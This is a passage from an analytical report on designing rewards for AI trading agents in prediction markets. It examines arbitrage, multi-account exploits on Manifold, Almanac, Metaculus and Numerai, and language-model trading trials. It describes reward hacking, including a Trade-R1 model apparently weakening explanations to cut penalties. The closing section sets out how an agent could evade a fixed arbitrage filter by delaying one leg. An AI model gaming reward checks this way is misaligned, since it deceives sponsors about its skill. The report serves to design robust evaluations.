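A z above about 1.6 is significant at the 5% level, as long as the bets are independent. The arbitrageur's 30 purchases in the earlier table, priced at 41, 33 and 21 cents as in the opening example, include ten winners. The prices implied 9.5, so z is only 0.2. Significant profit without significant accuracy suggests arbitrage, market-making or good order placement, although some forecasters will also fail to show significant accuracy.

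An accuracy benchmark should specify which price it uses, how it weights trades and which traders it covers. If every share counts equally, the average automated trader can't make money on shares held until settlement while winning no more often than the prices it paid imply. Della Vedova's results can still be consistent if the benchmark uses a different price from the one the trader paid, counts trades equally regardless of size, or includes traders who sell before settlement. The choice of price also affects how execution is measured. The usual standard is the volume-weighted average price, which includes trades made after the purchase, so later news can change a trader's score. In this study, that standard produced a spurious negative correlation between accuracy and execution and understated the persistence of execution by a factor of five.

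*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a similar pattern in election markets. Among people with more than 100 trades, those who traded both sides accounted for four-fifths of the volume and won 50.7% of their positions, slightly less than the 51.4% that prices implied. Those who stuck to one side won 59.6% against an implied 51.0% (z = 25.8). That would be overwhelming evidence of skill if the positions were independent, but they all concerned one election, and the paper concludes that the result could be luck. A filter should therefore use the number of events as its sample size, rather than the number of trades.

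An agent rewarded for profit can therefore improve its score a great deal by learning when and how to place orders. But deducting the whole execution component would go too far. About 70% of the automated traders' advantage came from timing, since they bought more than eight days before settlement on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. A good forecast may be what allows a trader to buy at 50 cents before the price reaches 85. A sponsor that wants only forecasts can collect the agent's probabilities at fixed times and apply a fixed betting rule like the one Turtel and colleagues used.

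### Thirty wins at 98 cents

Suppose a contract costs 98 cents and has exactly a 98% chance of paying. The buyer gains 2 cents or loses 98, and the average is zero. The chance of winning 30 such bets in a row, if they are independent, is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545.

So about 55% of people who do this without any edge will have 30 wins and no losses. If they buy one share of each contract, they will have earned 60 cents in total, while anyone with exactly one loss will be down 40 cents.

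The direction-reversal test is valid for someone who picks sides by coin toss, but it passes too many unskilled traders who always buy the favourite. Reversing a winning purchase at 98 cents gives a loss of 2 cents, so the simulations never include the 98-cent loss that the trader risked. Winning all ten bets gives a p-value of 0.001, and 82% of buyers without an edge do so at this price. Even over 30 bets, 55% of them win every one, although the test should pass only about 5% of people without skill.

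Checking for persistence doesn't help. If a sponsor splits the 30 bets in half, someone who wins every bet in the first half has a 74% chance of winning every bet in the second, well above the 44% persistence among Polymarket's skilled winners. It isn't clear how many of those winners simply bought favourites, but researchers could find out by repeating the test without purchases above 90 cents.

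The price-based test works much better. Prices imply 29.4 wins out of 30, so a perfect record gives a z of only 0.8. A small general bias in prices can still produce a passing score, however. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that high-probability shares have earned positive returns on Polymarket, perhaps partly because buyers want payment for waiting. Someone who bought every favourite could therefore eventually pass without having an opinion about any of them.

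### Imitating a skilled trader

Fund managers can create the same kind of record with options and other derivatives. In general, an account that starts with $1, makes only fairly priced bets and can't go below zero has an average final value of $1, whatever its strategy. Its chance of finishing with at least G dollars therefore can't exceed 1/G, because otherwise those outcomes alone would raise the average above $1. A single fair bet that pays G dollars with probability 1/G reaches this limit.

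If a skilled manager reliably beats the safe return by 4% a year, an imitator therefore has a 1/1.04 chance, or about 96%, of matching that record each year. After five years, 82% of imitators still match the skilled manager's returns, and the rest have lost everything. The same arithmetic applies to the 98-cent bets. Someone who stakes the whole account each time has 1.83 times the original money after 30 wins in a row, and the chance of winning all 30 is 1/1.83.

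Suppose a sponsor gives each trader $10,000, pays them 20% of any profit and bears any losses. A successful imitator ends with about $18,330 and receives a bonus of about $1,670. The average bonus across all imitators is about $910, although their average trading profit is zero.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) derives bounds on how much unskilled managers can capture of the fees intended for skilled ones. The amount remains substantial even if the investor postpones bonuses, claws them back after losses or imposes outright penalties. Postponement helps only if the rare loss happens before the bonus is due. The paper concludes that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their histories of returns. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), makes an exception for investors who know which strategies the managers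 use.

Thirty gains of 2% look the same in a list of returns whether they came from 98-cent shares or from complete sets, but a prediction market sponsor can often tell which from the trade records. Each 98-cent purchase carried a risk of total loss, and the price gives a rough estimate of that risk. The estimate fails when traders have overlooked a danger, such as a clause in the settlement rules. If the true chance of winning is 97%, the buyer loses a cent per share on average but still has a 40% chance of 30 straight wins.

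Penalties are also easier to impose on a model in training than on a person, who may refuse to enter a contest that could cost them $10,000. A designer can give the model the full negative reward for any loss. The fair 98-cent bets then earn zero on average, so training has no average gain to reinforce. This protection disappears if the designer sets a minimum reward or replaces a bankrupt account without counting the loss.

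### A measure that penalises rare losses

Common performance measures are easy to manipulate. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the safe rate by its standard deviation, is enormous for a series of small gains with almost no variation. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) proposed an alternative in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*:

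Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ)].

Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each period in years, rₜ is the account's return in period t and fₜ is the safe return. The constant ρ, often between 2 and 4, sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. Θ is roughly how far above the safe rate a riskless return would have to be to be as good as the account's record. As ρ approaches 1, Θ becomes the average growth in log wealth, which *KellyBench* uses as its reward.

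When ρ is above 1, a large loss sharply raises the average inside the logarithm, which lowers Θ. "Manipulation-proof" means someone without information can't expect to improve the score by moving away from the benchmark portfolio, whether by trading options or by changing strategy partway through.

Suppose a trader puts 10% of the account into each 98-cent contract. With ρ = 3, no interest and each bet counted as one period, the scores are:

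| Record of 30 bets | Θ per bet |
|---|---|
| 30 wins | +0.20% |
| 29 wins and 1 loss | −0.19% |
| Average over all such traders | About −0.03% |
| Riskless gain of 0.204% every time | +0.20% |

The average score is negative, so a reward equal to Θ would discourage the strategy. But 55% of the traders still have a positive score, because Θ can penalise only losses that have already happened. If the sponsor pays for positive scores and ignores negative ones, the imitators profit again. Like a log-wealth reward, Θ is raised by riskless gains, so the sponsor still has to deduct them before calculating Θ.

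### How many bets would expose the strategy

At a fair price p, the chance of at least one loss in n independent bets is 1 − pⁿ. That gives the number of bets needed before an imitator will probably have lost once:

| Price | Chance of no loss in 30 bets | Bets for a 95% chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 4% | 29 |
| 98 cents | 55% | 149 |
| 99 cents | 74% | 299 |
| 99.9 cents | 97% | 2,995 |

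The number is about 3/(1 − p), so a trader can delay discovery by buying more expensive contracts. Each win earns less, but a larger stake can make up for that.

One loss doesn't prove that a trader lacks skill, either. Suppose a forecaster finds 98-cent contracts that have a 99% chance of paying. This edge is valuable because the contracts are half as likely to lose as their price implies. A sponsor needs about 1,000 settled bets to distinguish this forecaster from someone with no edge, using a test at the 5% significance level that detects the skill 80% of the time. If the sponsor instead required 149 straight wins, the skilled forecaster would pass only 22% of the time.

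All these figures assume that the bets fail independently. But 149 contracts on the same exchange, or on different consequences of one election, might all pay, or many of them might fail together. The sponsor should group contracts that could fail for the same reason and count each group once, which can reduce a long winning record to a few observations.

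## Published rules: what existing reward systems exclude

Manifold, Almanac, Metaculus and Numerai all rank or pay forecasters under published rules, which show what the designers intended to exclude from rewards. Designers rarely report error rates for such rules, and none of these four gives one alongside its rules.

### Manifold: choosing which markets count

On Manifold, people bet a play currency, mana, on questions that other users write. Moderators can change three settings on each market independently. A "ranked" market counts towards the leagues in which users compete. A "subsidised" market earns bonuses for its creator and gets extra mana to trade against. An "unlisted" market is visible only to people who have its address, never counts as ranked, and by default gets no subsidy. Manifold's *Ian James public leagues writeup*, a design note, proposed grouping people by portfolio size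 and ranking each group by weekly profit.

Every market starts out ranked. Moderators can unrank it if:

- it is about itself or about the results of the leagues;
- pure chance decides it, as with a coin flip;
- only the creator or close friends can know the answer ("Will I eat pizza tonight?");
- it doesn't predict anything;
- it can never settle, or could settle only one way.

A personal question can stay ranked if its creator doesn't trade on it, gives friends no inside advantage, and states at the start what evidence will settle it.

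Under the guidelines, Manifold pays a question's creator a subsidy of 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each later one, up to 10,000 traders. A question with 50 traders earns its creator 250 mana regardless of the outcome. Manifold also adds 20 mana of liquidity for each of the first 50 traders and 5 for each later one. Moderators can stop these payments for most of the reasons that make a market unranked, and for spam and near-exact duplicates. But they don't take back bonuses already paid, so a creator can profit from a bad question until a moderator notices it.

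A duplicate market can lose its subsidy, but duplication isn't on the list of reasons to unrank a market. If two copies of a question trade at 40% and 50%, someone can buy Yes in the first and No in the second for a nearly riskless gain, and the profit still counts towards the leagues. The guidelines classify markets, not trades, so they don't cover complete sets, hedges or purchases made after the answer is public.

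Users have complained about such income. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a forum post by someone who had used the site on about 400 consecutive days, lists ways to get mana without predicting well. People could buy it, write popular questions, bet on tasks they had set themselves, or trade after the answer had appeared in the comments. They could also go into debt on bad bets and start again with a new account, or make mana from "whalebait", markets where the result depends on how much rich users spend. In one of these, Whales vs. Minnows, users bet on whether traders would hold at least 10,000 times as many Yes shares as there were traders holding No.

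A commenter called "Manifold user" replied that a redesign had dealt with about four and a half of the post's six complaints. They describe themselves as a frequent user, although they sometimes write "we" about the site's decisions. They said that creators now fund their own markets and earn only fees, and that Manifold no longer lends mana. The claim about creators conflicts with the bonuses in Manifold's guidelines, but the guidelines are undated and those amounts may be out of date.

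The commenter also says the ranking of top traders now leaves out whalebait profits. The guidelines don't mention whalebait by name, but the rule against self-referential markets seems to cover it. The site's top trader at the time, a good forecaster, had made half their profit from Whales vs. Minnows and still ranks third without it. The event's biggest winner later lost everything on bad predictions, so whalebait profit was evidently a poor guide to skill.

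Traders can still profit by buying late. The post's author reported finding free mana for day-old news near the top of the site, and the commenter replied that such gains are now usually worth cents. Gains that small don't matter to people, but an automated trader could collect thousands of them.

### Almanac: paying for trades on Polymarket

Almanac is a trading site that places its users' orders on Polymarket and pays extra to the users it considers informative. The company Sportstensor runs it as subnet 41 of Bittensor, a crypto network that distributes new tokens to specialised projects, which pass them on to participants called miners. TAO Daily's *The Truth About Almanac* points out that miners can earn twice, from their trades and from the tokens. Almanac's rules control only the token payments.

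Almanac's *Supporting Document* describes "arbitrage, crowd sentiment, or bonding" as noise. Bonding appears to mean buying nearly certain contracts. The scoring has two phases:

1. Almanac removes tiny ("dust") orders, spam and copy trading. Traders also need a minimum level of activity and history to be eligible.
2. It evaluates each remaining trader's return on investment, consistency and contribution to market accuracy. Daily payments depend on "qualified" trading volume and past returns, with more weight on recent results.

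The document defines qualified volume as meaningful winning trades with real money at risk. It includes no test for arbitrage, hedged accounts, high-priced contracts or wash trading. It also gives no formulas or thresholds, so the scoring code could contain tests that the document omits.

An arbitrageur would do well if judged only by the stated criteria. Almanac charges a 1% fee on every trade, so a complete set priced at 95 cents costs about 96 cents and returns 4.2% every time. One of the purchases always wins, which may count as qualified volume. A buyer of 98-cent contracts still earns about 1% per win after the fee. As calculated earlier, a buyer with no edge has a 55% chance of winning 30 of these in a row. The fee removes the profit only when a position costs more than about 99 cents. Almanac's accuracy measure might give such trades little credit, depending on how it works.

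Someone with two accounts could also buy $1,000 of Yes with one and $1,000 of No with the other, both at 50 cents. The fees come to $20. One account then shows a winning trade with a return of about 98%, and the owner can abandon the other. The owner profits if the winning account collects more than $20 in rewards.

It is unclear whether rewards would exceed the 1% fee. Almanac put the miners' pool at roughly 7,500 to 10,000 a day, presumably in dollars, when total trading volume was approaching $1 million. A 1% fee on that volume comes to about $10,000, so one day's pool was worth almost as much as all the fees collected so far. But the pool pays out only as traders reach performance thresholds. TAO Daily's *Almanac Closed Beta* reports that 40 traders generated $19,148 of volume in the first week and received $7.86 in rewards, far less than the $191 that a 1% fee would have cost them.

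TAO Daily's *Sportstensor* describes a plan to cap miners' token rewards at what the site earns in fees. If Almanac adopted it, miners as a group couldn't profit from trading with themselves, but a single owner still could by taking a share of the fees that other people paid.

### Metaculus: scoring forecasters against each other

Metaculus asks for probabilities instead of trades, and some of its rules are meant to stop forecasters from copying the crowd. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score, which can be written as

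100 × (ln pᵢ − average of ln pⱼ over the other forecasters),

where p is the probability that each person gave to the outcome that occurred. The scores on any question add up to zero.

The community prediction, a median that accounts for the age of forecasts, tends to have a positive peer score. Metaculus says this is because it is less noisy and less biased than most individual forecasts. The averaging exploit described earlier also contributes. If two people forecast 20% and 80%, a third who forecasts 50% gains about 22 points whatever happens.

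Metaculus previously used a relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others. Copying that median scored zero. The median is hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, and Metaculus says many found this demoralising. Copiers could still win prize money, because the older system divided it in proportion to e^score × coverage, where coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which the person had an active forecast. A copier with a score of zero and full coverage got e⁰ × 1 = 1 share. Under the current system, a total score of zero earns nothing, but copying the crowd usually produces a positive score.

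To prevent copying, Metaculus initially hides the community prediction on many tournament questions. It can also make this hidden period count for half or all of a question's coverage. In a reply to a reader, Metaculus said that hidden periods reduce the problem "somewhat" and suggested a ranking based only on each person's last forecast before the reveal. Its "spot" scores already use that forecast. This prevents forecasters from copying Metaculus's own crowd, but they can still copy a price from Polymarket.

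The prize formula can also reward someone for making opposite forecasts from two accounts when questions are correlated. Each person's share of the money is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and someone with a negative total owes nothing. Suppose everyone in a large tournament says 50% on ten questions that all depend on the same election. One person opens two accounts and forecasts 80% on every question from the first and 20% from the second. If all ten events happen, the first account finishes with about +470 points and the second with about −916. If none happens, the scores are reversed. Either way, one account gets a large claim on the prize. If the questions were independent, each account would expect to lose about 22 points per question, so the trick would usually fail.

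Metaculus says its method is essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated. Its defence against paired accounts therefore depends partly on staff noticing which questions are linked. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* expresses doubt that reputation systems of this kind could yet keep working once they had real-world consequences.

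### Numerai: penalties and original contributions

Numerai is a hedge fund that trades on stock-market predictions from outside data scientists. In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, an early participant recalls that bad predictions once carried no penalty, so some people uploaded thousands of random ones. Participants who want to be paid must now lock up, or "stake", a cryptocurrency called NMR. Numerai adds to the stake after a good score and destroys part of it after a bad one.

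Under the current rules in Numerai's *Staking*, the return on a stake in the main tournament is

3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, limited to between −100% and +100%.

CORR measures how well predictions match later stock performance, and MMC measures what they add to everyone else's predictions. Random predictions now pay about zero on average, so submitting them in bulk is pointless.

This defence works only if penalties are as large as rewards. Numerai once paid a bonus to models near the top of its leaderboard, with no matching penalty at the bottom. Someone could stake equal amounts on two models that made opposite predictions, so their ordinary gains and losses cancelled, and collect the bonus on whichever did well.

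Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes an exploit that used three accounts. A staff member suspected Madmin, a leading account, and compared it with one called Madmax. Their scores weren't exact opposites, so comparing the pair was inconclusive. The staff member then found a third account, The_Guy, which had started staking the same amount on the same day. The three accounts' scores added up to zero in every round. They began with 40 NMR each in October 2019 and ended with 222 NMR in total, a gain of 85% in under six months. Searching for such groups without clues is difficult because 1,000 accounts can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

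Even with this evidence, the decision required judgement. Numerai first announced that it would reverse the payouts and ban the accounts. It then let the owner keep the money and continue competing without the bonus, which it removed for everyone. It reasoned that an owner who wanted no risk would have rebalanced the stakes as one account grew, and that participants shouldn't have to guess which strategies the staff would punish.

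A planned change could bring back a similar opportunity. For rounds opening from 6 November 2026, Numerai intends to raise the maximum gain to 200% while leaving the maximum loss at 100%, using revised versions of the two scores. If these still change sign when someone reverses every prediction, a pair of opposite models with equal stakes will break even at scores between −1 and 1 and profit beyond that range. At 1.5, one model gains 150% and the other loses 100%. The new formula is 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, so an NCORR of 0.05 and an NMMC of 0.02, for example, would give a score just above 1. Later in November, Numerai also plans to reduce gains for models whose predictions change a lot. That could make some pairs unprofitable, but slowly changing models will keep their full gains. The owner would still bear the risk that NMR falls in price.

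MMC addresses borrowed predictions. Numerai combines the staked models into a "Meta Model", which it uses for trading. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* sets out the calculation. Numerai converts both sets of predictions to a common scale, subtracts the part of a submission that the Meta Model can reproduce, and measures the covariance of the remainder with the target. If ρ is the correlation between the submission and the Meta Model, this amounts to

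MMC = covariance of submission with target − ρ × covariance of Meta Model with target.

Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the target is 0.03. An exact copy of the Meta Model has an MMC of zero. A less accurate but more original model, with a covariance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.2 with the Meta Model, has an MMC of 0.014. If CORR roughly equals the covariance, the copy earns 9% on its stake and the original model earns 27%. The formula therefore pays more for originality, but it still pays for copied signal through CORR.

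Numerai's earlier payout options show why participants shouldn't be able to choose their own filter. Numerai once let participants choose to be paid for MMC, and later for True Contribution, which its *True Contribution Details* describes as an estimate of how much a submission improves the fund's returns. Numerai's *Changing Scoring Payouts Again to MMC Only* reports that many users staked heavily on CORR alone, and that many large stakers had persistently negative True Contribution. Numerai replaced True Contribution with MMC for rounds from January 2024, partly because MMC was more stable and participants could calculate it themselves.

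MMC can also penalise original work. In the cryptocurrency tournament, Numerai includes each model in the Meta Model used to score it. If one model has half the total stake and the rest is on unrelated noise, subtracting the Meta Model removes half of that model's own contribution. Scoring each model against a Meta Model that excludes it would avoid this.

### The rules side by side

| System | Input | Test | Action | Workaround or gap | Human judgement |
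|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold ranking | The market's question | Self-referential, random, private or unresolvable? | Stops counting towards leagues | Arbitrage between duplicates; late buying | Moderators decide |
| Manifold subsidy | The market's question | Similar, plus spam and duplicates | Future bonuses stop | Collect bonuses before a moderator acts | Moderators may spare a "valuable" market |
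| Almanac | Trades and returns | Tiny orders, spam and copying; then returns, consistency and accuracy | Excludes traders or sets their payment | No stated test for arbitrage, paired accounts, high prices or wash trades | None, according to Almanac |
| Metaculus | Probabilities over time | Better than other forecasters, partly before the crowd's forecast appears? | Sets share of prize | Copy an outside price; opposite accounts on linked questions | Staff judge which questions are correlated |
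| Numerai staking | Predictions and stakes | Positive or negative score? | Adds to or destroys stake | Opposite accounts where gains can exceed losses | Staff can void payouts |
| Numerai MMC | Predictions and the Meta Model | Anything useful left after subtracting the Meta Model? | Pays for the remainder | CORR still pays for shared signal | None in the formula |

Of these systems, only Manifold and Almanac let people trade on events, and neither has a published test for complete sets. A sponsor that copied their rules would have to add one.

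Manifold could measure part of its error rate with little work by having two moderators classify the same sample of markets independently. Frequent disagreement would mean that a market's ranking depends heavily on which moderator reviews it. Agreement wouldn't prove the decisions right, since both moderators could overlook the same kind of riskless profit. Almanac could run its scoring on past Polymarket records that contain known conversions and see how many of the traders who made them would have qualified for a reward.

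## Trials: language models that trade, and what they learn to exploit

Researchers have also let language models trade on real exchanges and in simulations, and have trained some directly on trading results. The models have lost money more often than they have found loopholes, but the trials show which kinds of riskless income a model could earn in a trading environment.

### Six models with $10,000 each

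In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own positions. It could search the web and take notes before placing orders. From 9 February, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
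|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

The average return on Polymarket is −1.1%, or −1.4% without the model that never traded. Zhang and colleagues give the Kalshi average over the same four weeks as −22.6%, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The average Kalshi account held about $8,620 on 14 February and $7,605 on 9 March, a loss of 12%. For the four-week loss to reach 22.6%, the accounts would have had to lose another 12% between 9 and 14 February.

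An account that only held cash would have finished first on Kalshi, and an account that did this on Polymarket did finish first. With competition this weak, a few dollars of riskless income would be enough to win.

The ranking is also noisy. In an earlier 23-day run, the test version of Grok 4.20 made 10.9%. In the main run, it was up 15.5% by 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% in one session when several related positions settled together, and it finished down 20%. Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi, so the contest mostly measured weather forecasting.

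### Which riskless income the design allows

Zhang and colleagues argue that a trader can profit only by finding events that the market has mispriced. But they prompt the models to maximise profit in either of two ways: betting on an outcome and holding the position until settlement, or trading on price movements and getting out early. They call the second method "market-making", though the term usually means posting quotes. This method contradicts their argument, because someone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 45 needs a view of what other traders will do, but not of the event. The models closed 51% to 83% of their positions early, and most models lost money on average when they did.

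The design blocked several kinds of income that don't depend on outcomes. The models could place only immediate orders, so they couldn't collect quoting rewards, maker rebates or the spread. Their listed tools included no way to split, merge or convert shares. Each account was separate, and a model trading on Kalshi could choose from only 29 series of contracts, which ruled out most searches for linked markets.

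Other kinds remain possible. Kalshi's list includes New York's daily high temperature, divided into several ranges. If the ranges cover every possible temperature, one share of each is a complete set. A model could also buy 98-cent contracts, or buy a temperature range in the evening once the day's high is clear. On Polymarket, the models could search the whole exchange for linked markets. A limit of 15% of the account in any one market restricts the size of these trades but doesn't prevent them.

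Zhang and colleagues report no arbitrage by any model, but they don't describe looking for it. Their evidence shows only that six models from early 2026 didn't make money by gaming the results, which is weaker than their claim that the results "cannot be gamed". They plan to add resting orders, which would let models earn income from quoting.

### Simulated fills that nobody would accept

Real trading is too slow and expensive for most training, so developers use simulations. In March, Zhang and colleagues ran four newer models for three days with simulated money at live prices. The simulated orders always filled, but exchanges often rejected live orders because nobody was offering shares at that price. The study's best return, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% on Polymarket, came from 76 of these simulated trades.

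A simulator that guarantees fills can create arbitrage that doesn't exist on the real exchange. If it takes the Yes and No prices from different moments, it can offer Yes at 45 cents and No at 50 simultaneously, which a real order book can't do. With $10,000 and the 15% limit, an agent could buy about 1,580 pairs and make $79. If the simulator immediately turned the pairs back into cash, as Kalshi does, the agent could repeat the trade every 45 minutes and make about $2,500 a day for as long as the error lasted.

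Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, built a more careful simulator from recordings of four Kalshi events, with about 379,000 snapshots of the order book and 297,000 trades. An immediate order must match an offer in the recorded book. A resting order joins the queue behind existing orders and fills only when enough recorded trades reach it. The simulator also charges fees, which can wipe out an arbitrage. For example, buying six temperature ranges at 40, 25, 15, 8, 5 and 3 cents costs 96 cents in total, for a gain of 4 cents before fees. At the taker rate in the benchmark's prompt, 7% × p × (1 − p), the fees on the six purchases total 4.9 cents, which turns the gain into a loss.

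In a replay, the recorded traders can't react to the agent, and no fee can fix this. After an agent buys a cheap share, the recording continues as if the purchase had never happened. Unless the simulator tracks the agent's purchases, the agent can buy the same share again at the next step. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that they don't model strategic reactions or delays.

They tested three agents with $1,000 for each event:

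| Agent | Total profit | Contracts traded |
|---|---|---|
| Price-band rule | +$66.68 | 714 |
| Random trades | −$5.13 | 83 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 nano) | −$110.62 | 2,077 |

The only agent that made money was a price-band rule that doesn't forecast events. It buys when a price falls well below its recent average and sells when it rises well above, mostly through resting orders. The strategy isn't riskless, and 96% of the profit came from one volatile Bitcoin event, so it may have been luck. But a reward based on profit would have favoured this rule over any agent that tried to forecast. The language model's prompt also suggested earning the spread, so a designer who wanted to reward only forecasts would have to change both the prompt and the reward.

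### Separating the forecast from the trade

A sponsor can avoid many of these problems by letting the model state probabilities while fixed code places the trades. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built Raven-Agent along these lines. Its trading code ranks contracts by

(p/q − 1) × 30/T,

where p is the model's probability, q is the price and T is the number of days to settlement (at least one). It then stakes a quarter of the amount that would maximise long-run growth if p were correct, which is ¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) of the account. Separate limits cap the stake on each trade and each event.

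To isolate the effect of the trading code, Wang and colleagues replayed one archive of forecasts under five sets of rules:

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, larger stakes for larger edges | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 where the edge exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
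| $10 on trades that pass Raven's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven's checks and stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The probabilities are the same in every row, yet the return varies by 71 percentage points. The forecasts were also poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Even the forecasts for the 42 trades that passed Raven's checks scored 0.258. Gu and colleagues' example showed that badly calibrated forecasts can still pick the right side, so the profit may be real, but it isn't evidence of good probabilities. The profit is also uncertain, because when Wang and colleagues added 90 earlier trades and used equal stakes, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%.

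Raven's separation of forecasting from trading is more useful to a sponsor than its profit, because a model that only states probabilities can't delay a trade or open a second account. But Raven's trading rules would make a bad reward because they favour nearly certain contracts. If a 98-cent contract settles tomorrow and the model gives it a 99% chance, the contract gets a ranking score of 0.31, and Raven's formula stakes 12.5% of the account on it before the limits apply. If a 50-cent contract settles in six months and the model gives it a 60% chance, it scores 0.03 and gets 5%.

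Fixed code can also collect arbitrage by accident. In the opening football example, the three results cost 41, 33 and 21 cents. A model with no information beyond the prices could scale these prices up so that they add to 100%, giving 43.2%, 34.7% and 22.1%. Every probability is then above its price, so the code buys all three shares and earns 5 cents without risk. The sponsor can prevent this by scaling the prices in the same way before comparing them with the forecast.

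### A learner that profits from its own price impact

The trials so far didn't train the traders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained one in a simulated market where a trader can profit without any view of what the asset is worth. The price follows

S_t = S_{t−1} + θ × sign(v_t) × |v_t|^δ + noise,

where v_t is the quantity the trader buys at step t, with negative numbers for sales. Each trade executes at S_{t−1} + κv_t, so larger orders get worse prices. The trader has 21 steps and must end with no holdings.

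With δ set to 0.1, an order twice as large moves the price only 7% more. Twenty small purchases therefore push the price up much further than one large sale brings it down. With the study's other settings (θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003), buying v shares at each of the first 20 steps and selling everything at the last earns

0.021 × v^1.1 − 0.126 × v²

on average. The maximum is about 0.0005, at v = 0.07.

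Tsaknaki and colleagues trained small neural networks on 500 simulated rounds and tested them on 1,000 more. The networks converged on this pattern of steady buying followed by one sale:

| Price noise per step | Average profit | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0051 | 0.001 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 0.01 |
| 0.0168 (based on Microsoft shares) | 0.0011 | 0.0434 | 0.40 |

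At the two lower noise levels, the average profit matches the calculated maximum for this pattern. At the realistic level, it is indistinguishable from zero. Tsaknaki and colleagues also tried a conventional method, estimating the market's parameters from 500 simulated orders and calculating a strategy from them. That strategy lost money on average at every noise level.

The study is weaker evidence of discovery than its title suggests. The training reward at each step was S_t × v_t − κv_t², which is higher for buying than for selling whatever the price does later. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the networks sold instead. The rules also forced the final sale. So the reward pushed the networks into one-way trading, and the market's formula made that profitable.

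These networks are also very different from language models. Their input is three numbers (current holdings, time and price) rather than text, and they train in a market with one asset and no opponents that adapt. Still, the strategy would exploit the weakness in revaluation noted earlier, because the trader's own purchases raise the price.

### What language models learn from profit

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models on profit in simulated markets and found that they learn what the training rewards, but only among actions they readily try. In one experiment, a model set prices against a rival that cheated by undercutting. A long price war would have deterred the rival and paid off, but the models rarely tried one and no run learned it. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned them, but in three of four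 runs they mostly used them only in situations similar to the forced ones. Simpler learners that try every action found the price war on their own, though slowly.

This suggests that a language model won't necessarily find every gap in a filter, but it will probably try anything its prompt mentions. It can also evade a filter by accident. In Prediction Arena, a model that bought one leg of an arbitrage in each trading cycle would leave at least 15 minutes between legs, so a filter that only matches legs bought within ten minutes of each other would miss the arbitrage.

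The closest experiment to training on filtered profit is *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick Chinese shares. The basic reward was the portfolio's ten-day return relative to an index. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the evidence supported the reasoning and the reasoning supported the choice. When that return was the only reward, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 while test returns rose from 32.6% to 37.6%.

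Multiplying r by the explanation score s lets a model shrink the penalty for a loss by explaining its choice badly. A loss of 10 with a perfect explanation brings a penalty of 10, but a score of 0.5 reduces the penalty to 5. Under this rule, the average score was 0.71 on winning choices and 0.58 on losing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned to avoid penalties this way. But the model couldn't have known which shares would fall, so it may instead have written weaker explanations for choices it had less reason to make.

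Multiplying gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s fixed the incentive, because a better explanation then always helps. The average score on losing choices rose to 0.97, and returns on Chinese shares stayed at 37.8%. On American shares, which weren't part of the training, the model made 15.3%, compared with 12.6% for a model trained on r alone and 16.9% for the original model. The tests covered only four months.

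The check in this experiment applies to explanations, not riskless income. No published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster on profit that excludes arbitrage and subsidy income, so the rest of this section is argument, supported by calculations on invented examples.

### Adapting to a fixed filter

If a filter removes the profit on any complete set that one account buys within ten minutes, an agent can get around it in at least three ways.

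An agent can delay one leg of an arbitrage. It buys the home win and the draw for 74 cents, waits eleven minutes, and buys the away win for about 21 cents. If the away price typically moves by 2 cents during the wait but doesn't rise on average, the agent still averages about 5 cents of profit per set. Some arbitrage gaps on Polymarket last long enough for this.

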